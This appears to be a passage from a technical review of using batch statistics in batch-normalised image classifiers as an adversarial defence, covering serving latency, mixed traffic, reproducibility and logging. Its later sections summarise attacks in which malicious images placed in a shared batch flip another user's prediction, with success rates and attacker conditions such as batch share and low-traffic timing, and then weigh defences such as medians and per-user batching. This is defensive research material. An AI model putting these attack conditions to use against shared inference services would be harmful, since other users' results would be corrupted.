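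Smaller networks can lose far more accuracy. Benz and colleagues' ResNet-20 classified 90.4% of moderately brightened CIFAR-10 images correctly with stored statistics, but only 82.6% with statistics from 32 such images. Awais and colleagues' ResNet-20 lost 4.9 points on clean images with batches of 128. If noise in the batch statistics were the only cause and the two networks were equally sensitive to it, quadrupling the batch should have cut the loss from 7.8 points to about 2. Some of the loss therefore probably has another cause, such as the difference between training crops and test images, and larger batches would not remove that part.

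The batch sizes of 8 or 32 that work for corruptions may be too small for attacks. A rough estimate of the batch statistics corrects most of the shift from a corruption such as Gaussian noise, but the shift that attacked inputs share is probably smaller and takes a more precise estimate to correct.

### Choosing a size for a particular model

Results vary so much between networks that an operator has to measure the effect on the model they intend to deploy. The most useful approach is to plot clean and robust accuracy against batch size, doubling the size from 1 to 512, with separate curves for batch and stored statistics. The stored-statistics curves should be flat, since batch size doesn't affect the output in that mode. If one isn't, the test is probably at fault. For example, the attack may weaken as the software averages the loss over more images.

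The relevant batch size is the number of inputs over which each layer computes its mean. Wu and Johnson note that in training this is normally the number on each processor, which can be much smaller than the total batch. Similarly, if a server divides 128 images evenly among four processors at inference, each layer computes its mean over only 32 images unless the processors share their statistics.

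For the clean curve, the tester divides the same test images into random batches, classifies them all, and repeats this several times with new batches. Schneider and colleagues warn that the images must be shuffled, because test sets often come sorted by class. Fitting the formula

accuracy ≈ A − a/N

to the larger sizes then separates two kinds of loss. The term a/N is the cost of noise, which larger batches reduce. The gap between A and the accuracy with stored statistics is a cost that remains at any size. If that gap is already too large, there is no point in looking for a better batch size.

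The robust curve takes more work because the tester has to compute a new attack at each batch size. Reusing images attacked in batches of 128 to test batches of 8 would be only a transfer attack, which could make the smaller size look safer than it is.

The tester should also draw separate curves for fully attacked batches and for one attacked image among clean companions, because they can lead to different choices. The second curve takes much more computation. Attacking 1,000 images for 100 steps requires 100,000 image passes through the network when every image in the batch is attacked, but 12.8 million when each attacked image has 127 clean companions. Averaging over several sets of companions multiplies that figure by the number of sets. A tester with limited computing power could measure a few sizes, such as 8, 32 and 128, and add others only near the point where the curves cross.

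Measuring small differences in robust accuracy takes many images. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and about 0.5 points with 10,000. In the dent study, batch statistics alone produced gains and losses of only 2 to 3 points. Using the same images for both kinds of statistics makes the comparison more precise.

A suitable batch size is the smallest at which batch statistics give clearly higher robust accuracy than stored statistics, with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. Every batch should be at least this large, since a service that averages 64 images per batch may still process some alone. Requests must also arrive quickly enough to fill these batches, and they must resemble the test images. If batch statistics don't give clearly higher robust accuracy at any size tested, the operator should keep the stored statistics.

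## Serving single and mixed requests in real time

If a defence needs at least 32 images per batch, a service that receives images one at a time has to hold the early ones until the rest arrive. When requests arrive evenly at r per second, the first request in a batch of N waits

(N − 1) / r seconds

and the average request waits half as long. At 50 requests a second, filling a batch of 32 makes the first request wait 0.62 seconds and the average one 0.31. At 5 a second, the figures are 6.2 and 3.1 seconds. The network's own computing time comes on top.

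| Requests per second | First request's wait, batch of 8 (s) | Batch of 32 (s) | Batch of 128 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.254 |

A service that must answer within a tenth of a second needs more than 310 requests a second to fill a batch of 32. Real traffic is also irregular. If requests arrive at random, averaging 50 a second, the first request in a batch waits 0.62 seconds on average, but in about one batch in twenty it waits more than 0.81 seconds. Splitting the traffic evenly among four servers that batch separately makes these waits four times as long.

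Some devices produce a batch by themselves. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang et al.) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has several cameras that each produce a stream of frames. Six cameras running at 30 frames a second deliver 36 images in 0.17 seconds. But consecutive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so the 36 images may estimate the mean little better than six would.

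### Batching with a time limit

Serving software usually limits the wait and lets the batch size vary. In Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, the operator sets a maximum batch size and a maximum delay, as NVIDIA's *Batchers* explains. The server sends a batch when it is full or when the delay runs out, whichever comes first. By default the delay is zero, and the server takes the requests that are waiting whenever the model is free.

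The delays in the documentation are short. NVIDIA's example uses 100 microseconds, and PyTorch's example for a ResNet-152 image classifier uses 10 milliseconds and a batch size of 3. Collecting 32 requests within 10 milliseconds would require a rate of 3,100 requests a second.

When a time limit closes each batch, batch size depends on traffic. Suppose the limit is 0.1 seconds, requests arrive at random and the model is always free. At 500 requests a second, the average batch has 51 images. At 50 a second it has 6, and about three quarters of batches have fewer than 8. At 5 a second, six batches in ten contain a single image, and batch statistics computed from one image can erase most of what the network needs. Dent's performance with batch statistics dropped quickly below about 10 images, so a service could have the tested level of robustness at midday and lose it at night, and an attacker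 can wait until traffic is low.

Wang and colleagues accept that a defence for single inputs would be "ideal for simplicity and latency", but argue that requiring batches is practical because cloud services already batch their inputs for efficiency. That argument applies only to busy services. When traffic is light, a server that batches for efficiency can send one image alone without losing anything, but a defence based on batch statistics may stop working. NVIDIA recommends tuning the maximum batch size and delay by measuring speed. With batch statistics, these settings also affect accuracy and robustness, so an engineer who shortens the delay to speed up responses may weaken the defence without noticing.

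If the wait limit expires while a batch is still small, the operator could switch to stored statistics. This keeps clean accuracy steady, but those requests get no protection from batch statistics. Blending the two is more gradual, because the weighting that Schneider and colleagues suggest shifts toward the stored values as the batch shrinks. Either way, the operator has to measure robust accuracy at the batch sizes that occur in service, weighted by the number of requests at each size.

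### Mixed traffic

Even a full batch may not have a mean that suits all its images. Suppose half the images come from a dim camera that gives a channel a mean of −1, and half from a bright one that gives it a mean of +1, each with variance 1. The batch then has mean 0 and variance 2, so normalisation centres the two groups on −0.71 and +0.71. Separate statistics for each camera would centre both groups on 0. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the mixture's mean, but that mean is still wrong for both cameras.

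Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, study a service that starts receiving images from a new camera while the old ones keep sending theirs. They trained ResNets on one kind of image after another, then adapted them to unlabelled images of the next kind. Without adaptation, accuracy averaged 50.6% on the earlier kinds and 30.4% on the new one. After adaptation, with the new kind's statistics applied to every image, accuracy was 39.3% on the earlier kinds and 56.4% on the new one. When each batch held one kind of image and used its own statistics, the figures were 64.7% and 56.7%. The adaptation methods also changed some weights, but Li Combeau and colleagues attribute most of the damage to sharing one set of statistics. The same model did clearly worse on batches that mixed the kinds of image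 than on sorted ones.

*Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams* (2024) isolates the effect of batch statistics on mixed traffic. It tests networks on shuffled streams of 15 types of corruption, including several kinds of noise, blur and weather, all at the highest severity. The rows below involve no weight updates.

| Test images | Batch size | Accuracy, stored statistics (%) | Accuracy, batch statistics (%) |
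|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 200 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 200 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| Corrupted ImageNet (ImageNet-C) | 64 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Batch statistics still helped on CIFAR-10, so mixing does not always cancel the benefit. On ImageNet-C, the small average drop in accuracy combines larger gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 2.2% to 7.2% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 58.7% to 52.0% on brightened images. In a shared service, users with noisy images would get more accurate predictions, while those with bright images would get less accurate ones.

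In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger batches solve the problem. They ran a ResNet-50 with a method called Tent on a mixture of the same 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Tent uses batch statistics. Like dent, it also updates the scales and shifts to make the network more confident, but it carries these updates from one batch to the next. The results therefore measure the combined effect of batch statistics and the updates.

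| Setting | Accuracy, severity 5 (%) | Accuracy, severity 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics, no updates | 18.0 | 39.8 |
| Tent, mixed, batch of 32 | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| Tent, mixed, batch of 64 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| Tent, mixed, batch of 128 | 4.0 | 46.7 |
| Tent, mixed, batch of 256 | 8.3 | 49.1 |
| Tent, mixed, batch of 512 | 12.4 | 49.0 |
| Tent, mixed, batch of 1,024 | 16.4 | 47.8 |
| Tent, each corruption separately, batch of 64 | 42.6 | 59.0 |

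Larger batches helped, but no batch size worked nearly as well as adapting to each corruption separately. At the highest severity, even a batch of 1,024 did worse than the unadapted network, and at 50 requests a second the first image would wait about 20 seconds for such a batch to fill.

The weight updates probably explain more of the improvement with larger batches than the more accurate statistics that Niu and colleagues credit. On the mixture with batches of 64, batch statistics alone scored 17.5% and Tent scored 2.3%, so the updates seem to have caused nearly all of the collapse. The mixture has 750,000 images, which means about 23,400 updates with batches of 32 but only about 730 with batches of 1,024. Niu and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so larger batches may have helped mainly by reducing the number of potentially harmful updates.

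They also list 31.5% accuracy before any updates when each corruption is tested separately. Stored statistics give 18.0% on the same corruptions, so the 31.5% probably comes from batch statistics alone. If so, replacing stored statistics with batch statistics raised accuracy by 13.5 points on separate corruptions but lowered it by half a point on the mixture.

Batches that mix clean images with several kinds of attack have the same problem.

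An operator who knows where each request comes from could sort requests into batches by source. NVIDIA's server batches requests in order of arrival, but it accepts custom rules about which requests may share a batch. Sorting makes requests wait longer. If ten cameras each send 5 images a second, filling a separate batch of 32 for each camera takes 6.2 seconds, compared with 0.62 seconds for a shared batch. Sorting is also impossible when the differences between images are unknown, as they are for an attack that the service hasn't detected.

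### Streams dominated by one class

Sorting by camera can also fill a batch with one class, because one camera often sees the same kind of object for a long time. If a camera above a conveyor belt sees only bottles for an hour, batch statistics remove part of what identifies a bottle, as they did in Vianna and colleagues' single-class batches.

Niu and colleagues tested the same problem on ImageNet-C by sending the images in class order, one corruption at a time, in batches of 64. At the highest severity, Tent's accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 42.6% when the classes were shuffled and 18.0% for the network with stored statistics. At severity 3, Tent's accuracy was 3.4%, compared with 39.8% for stored statistics. Tent's updates probably also lowered its accuracy, since a network that sees one class for a long time can learn to predict that class for every image.

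*NOTE* (2022) proposes an adaptation method for streams whose neighbouring images resemble each other. It also reports that methods that only recompute the statistics lose accuracy. Most of the methods tested recovered some accuracy with larger batches, because a larger batch is more likely to include several classes. A larger batch helps only if the stream changes class while the batch is filling. If the stream shows only bottles for an hour, a batch of 512 images from that hour contains no more classes than a batch of 32.

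A tester who shuffles the test set will miss this problem. Shuffling is the right way to estimate the effect of batch size, but a deployment test should also replay real traffic in its original order.

### Why the same image can get different answers

With batch statistics, the same image can produce different answers when it is sent in different batches. Suppose the image gives a channel an activation of 1.0, and ignore the division by the standard deviation. The layer outputs +0.6 if the batch mean is 0.4, but −0.3 if the mean is 1.3. The next step is commonly a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, so later layers receive a signal from the channel only in the first case.

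How often this happens depends on the size and makeup of the batches. If a channel has one activation per image and a standard deviation of 1, the means of two random batches of 32 typically differ by about 0.25, and a difference of 0.9 would be very unlikely. With batches of 2, the typical difference is 1.0. Large batches can differ just as much if one comes mainly from a bright camera and the other from a dim one.

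Because an image's result depends on the other images in its batch, a user who retries a rejected upload may find that it passes. An engineer who investigates a complaint by running the image alone may not reproduce the mistake. If the service caches answers, the other images in the first request's batch affect the answer given to everyone who sends the same image later.

### Rounding differences in other models

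Networks without batch statistics can also give answers that vary with the batch, for a different reason. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect the stored sum. Kernels, the routines that run on graphics processors, group additions in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size, so a change in traffic can change the last digits of a result.

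In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. With them, all 1,000 completions were identical. But they were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Later work aims to reduce the slowdown. *Detent* (2026), for example, is designed to run at close to normal speed.

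Batch-invariant kernels remove the rounding differences that come from batch size, but they can't make batch statistics reproducible. With batch statistics, each result depends on the contents of the other requests, so even exact arithmetic would give different answers in different batches. By design, this breaks the usual principle that batching choices "should change performance, not model results", which *Vosti* (2026) states in its specification for deterministic language-model serving.

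### Logging decisions and counting changed answers

To replay a decision made with batch statistics, an operator needs more than the image and the model version. The log should contain:

- the image after resizing and other preprocessing;
- the weights, the stored statistics, and the weight w if the network blends them;
- every other image in the batch, and how the server divided them among processors;
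- any statistics or weight updates carried over from earlier batches;
- the software version, the hardware and the numerical precision, if the replay has to match to the last digit.

Keeping every companion image means keeping other users' data to explain one user's result. The operator can instead record the means and variances that each layer used, then replay the image alone with those values as constants. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 normalised channels, so the record is 53,120 numbers, or about 212 kilobytes per batch at four bytes each. At 50 requests a second in full batches of 32, this comes to about 29 gigabytes a day. The replay reproduces the answer, apart from rounding, but the operator can't tell from the record which images made the statistics unusual.

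Standard monitoring doesn't provide this record. NVIDIA's server reports batch sizes only in aggregate, so a service that alternates between batches of 1 and 63 has the same average as one that always uses batches of 32.

Operators should also measure how often companions change answers before they deploy the defence. The tester submits each image with many different sets of companions drawn from real traffic, notes its most common answer, and computes

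changed-answer rate = answers that differ from the image's most common one / all answers

Accuracy can't replace this measure, because two runs with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones.

Finding rare changes takes many repetitions. If an image's answer changes in 1% of batches, testing it with 100 sets of companions has a 63% chance of revealing the change, and testing it with 300 has a 95% chance. If the tester scored only one image per batch, testing 1,000 images with 100 sets each would take 3.2 million image passes at a batch size of 32. Shuffling the 1,000 images into new batches 100 times and scoring all of them each time takes only 100,000. The tester should repeat the measurement with the small batches that form when traffic is low, and with companions that all come from one camera or one class.

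The tester can separate the effect of batch statistics from rounding by keeping the batch size fixed and changing only the other inputs in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes many common kernels as position-invariant, meaning that an input's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch if the batch size is fixed. With such kernels, a network that uses stored statistics should have a changed-answer rate of zero in this test. If the rate is higher, the tester should find out why before attributing the changes seen with batch statistics to the statistics themselves.

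## Protecting users whose requests share a batch

With batch statistics, an attacker can change the network's output for another user's image, without modifying that image, by getting unusual images into the same batch. The unusual images alter the mean and variance that the network applies to every image in the batch.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary images, and an attacker supplies 10 of the 200 images in a batch, each with an activation of around 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4. A user's image with an activation of 1 is then normalised to 0.21 instead of 1. The next layer computes its own statistics from these altered values, so the damage can grow with depth.

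With stored statistics, the layer outputs 1 whatever the other images contain. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) show in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that other inputs have no influence when the layer uses only stored statistics. The operator then loses any benefit from batch statistics. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, Wu and colleagues found that adapting to the batch raised accuracy by more than 5 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on ImageNet. Batch statistics helped much less under a strong adversarial attack, as in the dent study.

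### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues tested their Distribution Invading Attack on batches of 200 corrupted images. In each trial, they randomly picked one image as the victim and a wrong label as the target. The attack succeeded only if the network gave the victim that label. The attacker knew the network's weights and could read all the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The malicious images could contain any valid pixel values.

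The table shows the success rate with batch statistics alone, over 750 trials for each CIFAR dataset and 375 for ImageNet. The final "C" in each name marks the corrupted version of the dataset.

| Dataset | 5 malicious images (%) | 10 (%) | 20 (%) | 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | not reported | 25.87 | 55.47 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100-C | not reported | 46.80 | 93.73 | 100.00 |
| ImageNet-C | 80.80 | 99.47 | 100.00 | not reported |

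An attacker can also try to degrade predictions for everyone in the batch. Twenty malicious images raised the error rate on other users' ImageNet-C images from 47.79% to 79.03%, and forty raised it on CIFAR-10-C from 10.73% to 28.02%.

An attack can succeed without making the model's other answers or the malicious images look suspicious. When the attacker tried to avoid affecting other users, 40 malicious images still succeeded against the chosen CIFAR-10-C victim in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other images fell by only about 2 points. When Wu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 8/255, which is almost invisible, 32 malicious images were enough for nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

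The results are best read as a worst case. Their least realistic condition is that the attacker can see the other images in the batch. The attacker has to read those images, spend 500 optimisation steps on the malicious ones and get them into the same batch before it closes. A live service that holds requests for 10 milliseconds doesn't leave time for that, but an overnight job working through a stored queue might.

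The attacker's share of the batch matters more than the number of images. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10-C with about 20% of each batch malicious. The attack succeeded in 83.9% of trials with batches of 200 and in 84.6% with batches of 16, where 20% is about three images. In a test on street scenes, a single malicious image in a batch of three changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image in 69% of trials.

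An attacker therefore needs fewer requests when traffic is light. To make up 20% of the traffic, the attacker has to send 12.5 requests a second when honest users send 50, but only 1.25 when honest users send 5.

### Batch statistics and weight updates

Many methods in this literature, including Tent, also update the network's scales and shifts as images arrive. Wu and colleagues tested five of them, and the updates made the attack less successful. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 80.80% of trials against batch statistics alone and in 57.87% to 75.73% against the methods with updates. When the updates were five times larger, it succeeded in 32.00% to 52.00%.

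Part of that fall may have occurred because the attack ignored the weight updates when it optimised the malicious images. At the normal update size, however, accounting for them generally changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. The shared mean and variance are therefore enough for an attacker who can see the batch, even without weight updates.

With batch statistics alone, the harm ends with the batch, since the next batch has its own mean and variance, but updated weights carry it into later batches. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that needs no access to the weights and gradually makes a continually updated network collapse. The damage from this attack can't accumulate in a service that uses batch statistics without updates.

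Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that Wu and colleagues may have overstated the danger to adaptive networks, because the malicious images Wu and colleagues used could be tailored to the statistics of one batch without corrupting what the network learns. This is a fair criticism of a claim about learning, but it does little to reassure an operator who wants to use batch statistics as a defence, because the attack exploits those statistics.

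### Attackers who cannot see other users' images

Su and colleagues also set more realistic limits on the attacker, who knows the original weights but not the updated ones, sees only the images they submitted, and has to attack while the service is running. Su and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' attack to these limits by using the attacker's own images in place of other users' images. The table shows the error rate on other users' images, averaged over seven adaptation methods for the CIFAR datasets and four for ImageNet-C.

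| Dataset | No attack (%) | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted (%) | Su and colleagues' strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 18.28 | 20.05 | 36.25 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 37.77 | 43.65 | 53.65 |
| ImageNet-C | 60.30 | 62.79 | 68.04 |

The earlier attack did little damage on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C when the attacker couldn't see the other images. The new attack did much more, but mainly to methods that update their weights without safeguards. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised Tent's error rate from 19.72% to 73.86%, while the error rate of CoTTA, which averages its weights over time, rose only from 16.46% to 17.54%. If both methods normalise with batch statistics, as most such methods do, the weight updates caused most of the harm. However, these experiments measured errors on all users' images, and an attacker may need less influence to change the answer for one chosen image.

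*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that removes another requirement, that the attacker know the images' correct labels. The paper reports that this attack nearly matched the strongest earlier ones and in some cases did better, with an error rate more than 4% higher on CIFAR-10-C.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (May 2026) describes the most successful attack without access to other users' data. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, about 90% of the victims' images received the label the attacker wanted, compared with about 3% without an attack. The distribution of predicted labels hardly changed, so an operator monitoring it would probably not have noticed the attack.

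Two conditions made this easier. First, the attacker supplied half of every batch, which is a large share of a busy service's traffic. The average success rate was about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%. Second, the victims' images carried a mark chosen by the attacker, such as a patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern. The attacker doesn't have to alter the victim's file to add a mark, because a camera can pick up a sticker on a real object.

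It is unclear how much of this success came from batch statistics. The malicious images were optimised through the shared mean and variance of the original network, with no weight updates, which suggests that batch statistics caused much of it. But every network under attack also updated its weights, and switching to CoTTA's averaged weights cut the success rate to about 13%. A simple change to the malicious images then raised it to about 41%. Testing the same images on a network that uses batch statistics but keeps its weights fixed would separate the two causes.

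### Adversarially trained networks

Wu and colleagues first tried replacing the normally trained network with an adversarially trained one, which should react less to manipulated images. On ImageNet-C, this cut the attack's success by about 80% with 8 malicious images per batch, but with 32 the attack still succeeded in more than 70% of trials.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Three adversarially trained Wide ResNets scored 87.0% to 88.3% on CIFAR-10 with stored statistics, compared with 94.8% for a normally trained one. Combining adversarial training with batch statistics may also have little benefit, since batch statistics lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in the dent study. An operator with such a network could keep its stored statistics, which would prevent malicious requests from affecting others in the same batch.

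### Blended statistics and stored statistics in the last layers

Blending the batch's mean and variance with the stored ones limits how far malicious images can move them. Wu and colleagues recommend a weight w of 0.6 on the stored statistics. One sentence in their paper reverses the meaning of w, but in their formula and analysis a weight of 1 means stored statistics only. At 0.6, attacks using twenty malicious images succeeded in about 20% of trials against adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. Accuracy on corrupted images was generally best at about 0.5 and fell sharply above 0.7.

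At this weight, blending also removes only 40% of any shift that adversarial inputs share. None of these experiments measured robust accuracy with blended statistics, so they don't show whether any weight protects users from malicious requests in the same batch and still helps against adversarial inputs.

A second remedy is to stop using batch statistics in the layers where malicious images disturb them most. In a network with 53 batch normalisation layers, Wu and colleagues found that these images barely changed the statistics in most layers but shifted them sharply in the last few. They therefore used only stored statistics in up to 16 of the last layers and a blend of stored and batch statistics in the rest. This lowered accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by about 2 points at most, but it would leave in place any shift that adversarial inputs share in those last layers.

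Together, the two remedies cut the success rate of twenty malicious images against a normally trained network from 100% to about 50%. With forty malicious images, they reduced success by only about 20%, so most attacks still worked. An attacker can therefore overcome much of the protection by sending more images. The remedies worked better on the adversarially trained network, where they reduced success by about 70% at forty images.

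### Medians in place of means

Park and colleagues replace the batch mean with the median. One extreme image can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the honest users' values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. In the opening example, the attacker's ten images move the mean by 0.5 but the median by only about 0.07.

Their method, MedBN, protects the centre of the distribution better than its spread. It computes the variance as the average squared distance from the median, so extreme images can still inflate it. In the example, the standard deviation is again about 2.4, and the user's activation of 1 becomes 0.38, which is better than 0.21 but still far from 1. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but substantially reduced accuracy, so they kept the average.

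They tested MedBN on the most severe corruptions. Each batch of 200 images included 40 malicious ones for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet-C. They also tested Wu and colleagues' method, which combines blended statistics with stored statistics in the last layers.

| Dataset | Attack success, means (%) | Blend and stored last layers (%) | Medians (%) | Error without attack, means (%) | Error without attack, medians (%) |
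|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.91 | 33.91 | 19.16 | 14.92 | 15.19 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.78 | 16.62 | 2.80 | 40.08 | 40.77 |
| ImageNet-C | 97.78 | 32.18 | 0.36 | 66.62 | 69.55 |

Medians gave the most protection on all three datasets and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.9 points. Adding them to the blended combination reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10-C further, to 8.76%. Medians were less effective against attacks on the whole batch. With medians, forty malicious images still raised the CIFAR-10-C error rate from 15.19% to 22.34%. The error rate under the same attack was 31.02% with means. Protection weakened as the attacker's share of the batch grew, and eighty malicious images succeeded against a chosen CIFAR-10-C victim in 38.27% of trials.

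The true protection is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Park and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps, a fifth as many as Wu and colleagues, and their attack was weaker even against ordinary batch statistics (83.91% success on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.80%). Their adaptive attack, which tries to keep the median of the malicious images close to that of the honest ones, was not a demanding test either. Against Tent with medians, it succeeded in only 7.47% of trials, compared with 18.36% for the standard attack.

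A median also produces misleading gradients. A small change to any value other than the median does not change the median, so the gradient with respect to that value is zero. *Sample-wise* avoided this problem by optimising the malicious images on the original network with ordinary batch statistics and then sending them to networks with MedBN. The attacks succeeded in 72% to 84% of cases, compared with 79% to 96% without MedBN.

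MedBN might have failed even without misleading gradients, because the attacker controlled half of each batch and the guarantee for medians holds only below half. Repeating the test with transferred images and an attacker who controls only 10% or 20% of each batch would show how well MedBN protects users against a more plausible attack.

Unlike blending, medians let the layer remove the whole shift when an attack shifts every image in a batch equally, because the median moves by the same amount. Medians could therefore keep the intended benefit of batch statistics, but Park and colleagues tested them with corrupted images and malicious companions and did not measure robust accuracy under attack.

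### Filtering out suspicious images

Some adaptation methods ignore images on which the network is unsure, to try to exclude harmful ones. This removes few malicious images, because attackers can produce images that the network classifies confidently. In Park and colleagues' tests, malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained. In the *Sample-wise* experiments, the network was more confident about the malicious images than about the benign ones.

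### Separate batches for each user

These attacks work through shared batches, so an operator can stop one user from affecting another by never putting their images in the same batch. The separation has to be complete, because capping each account at 5 images in a batch of 200 would still leave an attacker with the 80.80% success rate that Wu and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C. An attacker with several accounts could also exceed the cap.

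Separating batches by user has the same drawbacks as sorting them by camera. The batches fill more slowly, and one class is more likely to dominate them. A user who sends only one image never fills a batch.

Images from one account may also come from different people. A company that checks photos uploaded by its customers may submit them all through one account, so an attacker's photo and a victim's can still share a batch. Preventing this would require separating batches by the original uploader, whom the service may not be able to identify.

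The operator could also process each request in a batch with trusted images that it supplies. No other user could then affect the result, but each request would need as much computation as a full batch. If the trusted images were typical of the training data, the extra computation would only produce a noisier version of the statistics the network already stores.

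## Using stored statistics or batch-free normalisation instead

Stored statistics avoid the delays, inconsistent answers and interference between users that batch statistics cause, but the network must then get its robustness another way. The options range from changing only the training to removing batch normalisation altogether.

### Stored statistics with adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves inference unchanged. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a tracker of benchmark scores, lists a best CIFAR-10 result of 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The adversarially trained network in the dent study scored 43.8% under the same attack and limit, and using batch statistics lowered that by 2 points. An operator would therefore gain far more from a better-trained network than from changing the statistics of a weaker one.

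CIFAR-100 is harder. The top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, was trained with 50 million synthetic images and has 42.7% robust accuracy and 75.2% clean accuracy. The next entry takes the same trained network and adds an operation that discards small variations in its activations. Robust accuracy seemed to rise to 44.8% under AutoAttack, but an attack that accounted for the added operation cut it to 42.3%, slightly below the original network's.

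The main drawback of training entirely on attacked images is lower accuracy on clean ones. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille's normally trained ResNet-152 scored 78.9% on clean images. The same architecture trained only on attacked images scored 62.3% on clean images and 39.2% under attack. Their PGD attack ran for 2,000 steps, changed each pixel by at most 16/255, and pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. This is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any wrong class, so accuracies under this attack can be compared only with one another.

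Xie and Yuille's network still had batch variances that differed from its running averages after training. To correct for this, they normalised with the running averages during the last 10 of the 110 epochs, so that the weights could adjust to the statistics used at inference. Robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2% with no extra training computation. If batch statistics seem to help an adversarially trained network, this correction is worth trying first, because the network can still process one image at a time.

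Better training can also remove the benefit of batch statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested this on corrupted ImageNet images, using the AlexNet-based error score described earlier. Batch statistics cut the score of a network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its score was 51.7, and batch statistics lowered it by only 0.1. For a larger network trained the same way, batch statistics raised the score from 45.7 to 47.3.

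### Statistics computed in advance

An operator who knows how deployment images differ from training images can replace the stored statistics before the service starts. The operator passes a sample of unlabelled images, for example from the new camera, through the network, computes each channel's mean and variance, and keeps those values fixed. About 1,000 images should be enough, judging by Wu and Johnson's results. The service still answers single requests at full speed, and the operator can replay a decision if there is a record of which statistics were in use. The new statistics fit only while conditions stay the same, so a change in lighting may require another sample.

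Recomputing the stored statistics from new inputs works better for a new camera than for an attack. When Walter and colleagues computed a normally trained network's statistics from attacked images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Xie and Yuille retrained all of a normally trained network's batch normalisation layers on attacked images, including the scales and shifts, and it still had 0% robust accuracy. Walter and colleagues had reached 29.5% with similar retraining on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation limit was half as large, so the outcome depends on the task. The reverse worked much better on ImageNet, where retraining the same layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Xie and Yuille don't report how much robustness was left.

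Precomputed statistics are more useful when the defender creates the shift, as in randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, it is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image below a certain total size.

The network has to classify noisy images well for this to work, and adversarially trained networks normally don't. Nandy and colleagues solved the problem by computing the statistics from noisy images and then freezing them. They tested a network trained against total changes of up to 3 on 500 ImageNet images. It classified 43.0% of them correctly with a guarantee against total changes of up to 0.5, 36.4% with a guarantee up to 1.0, and 27.0% with a guarantee up to 1.75.

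A total change of 1.0 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in such an image, it changes each one by about two thirds of a brightness level, and an attack limited to 4/255 per pixel can make a total change six times as large. The guarantee is also slow to compute. Nandy and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. It could be used to check a few important decisions later, but it is too slow for answering ordinary requests.

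### Separate statistics for clean and attacked inputs

An operator can also keep two sets of statistics, as in Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, which has separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. The network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly with the clean set. Its accuracy with the adversarial set was 64.4% on clean images and 38.3% on attacked ones.

The service can't get the better figure from each set, because its operator doesn't know whether an image has been attacked. A detector could choose the set, but an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools both the detector and the clean layers. Zhang and colleagues found that the clean layers offer almost no resistance.

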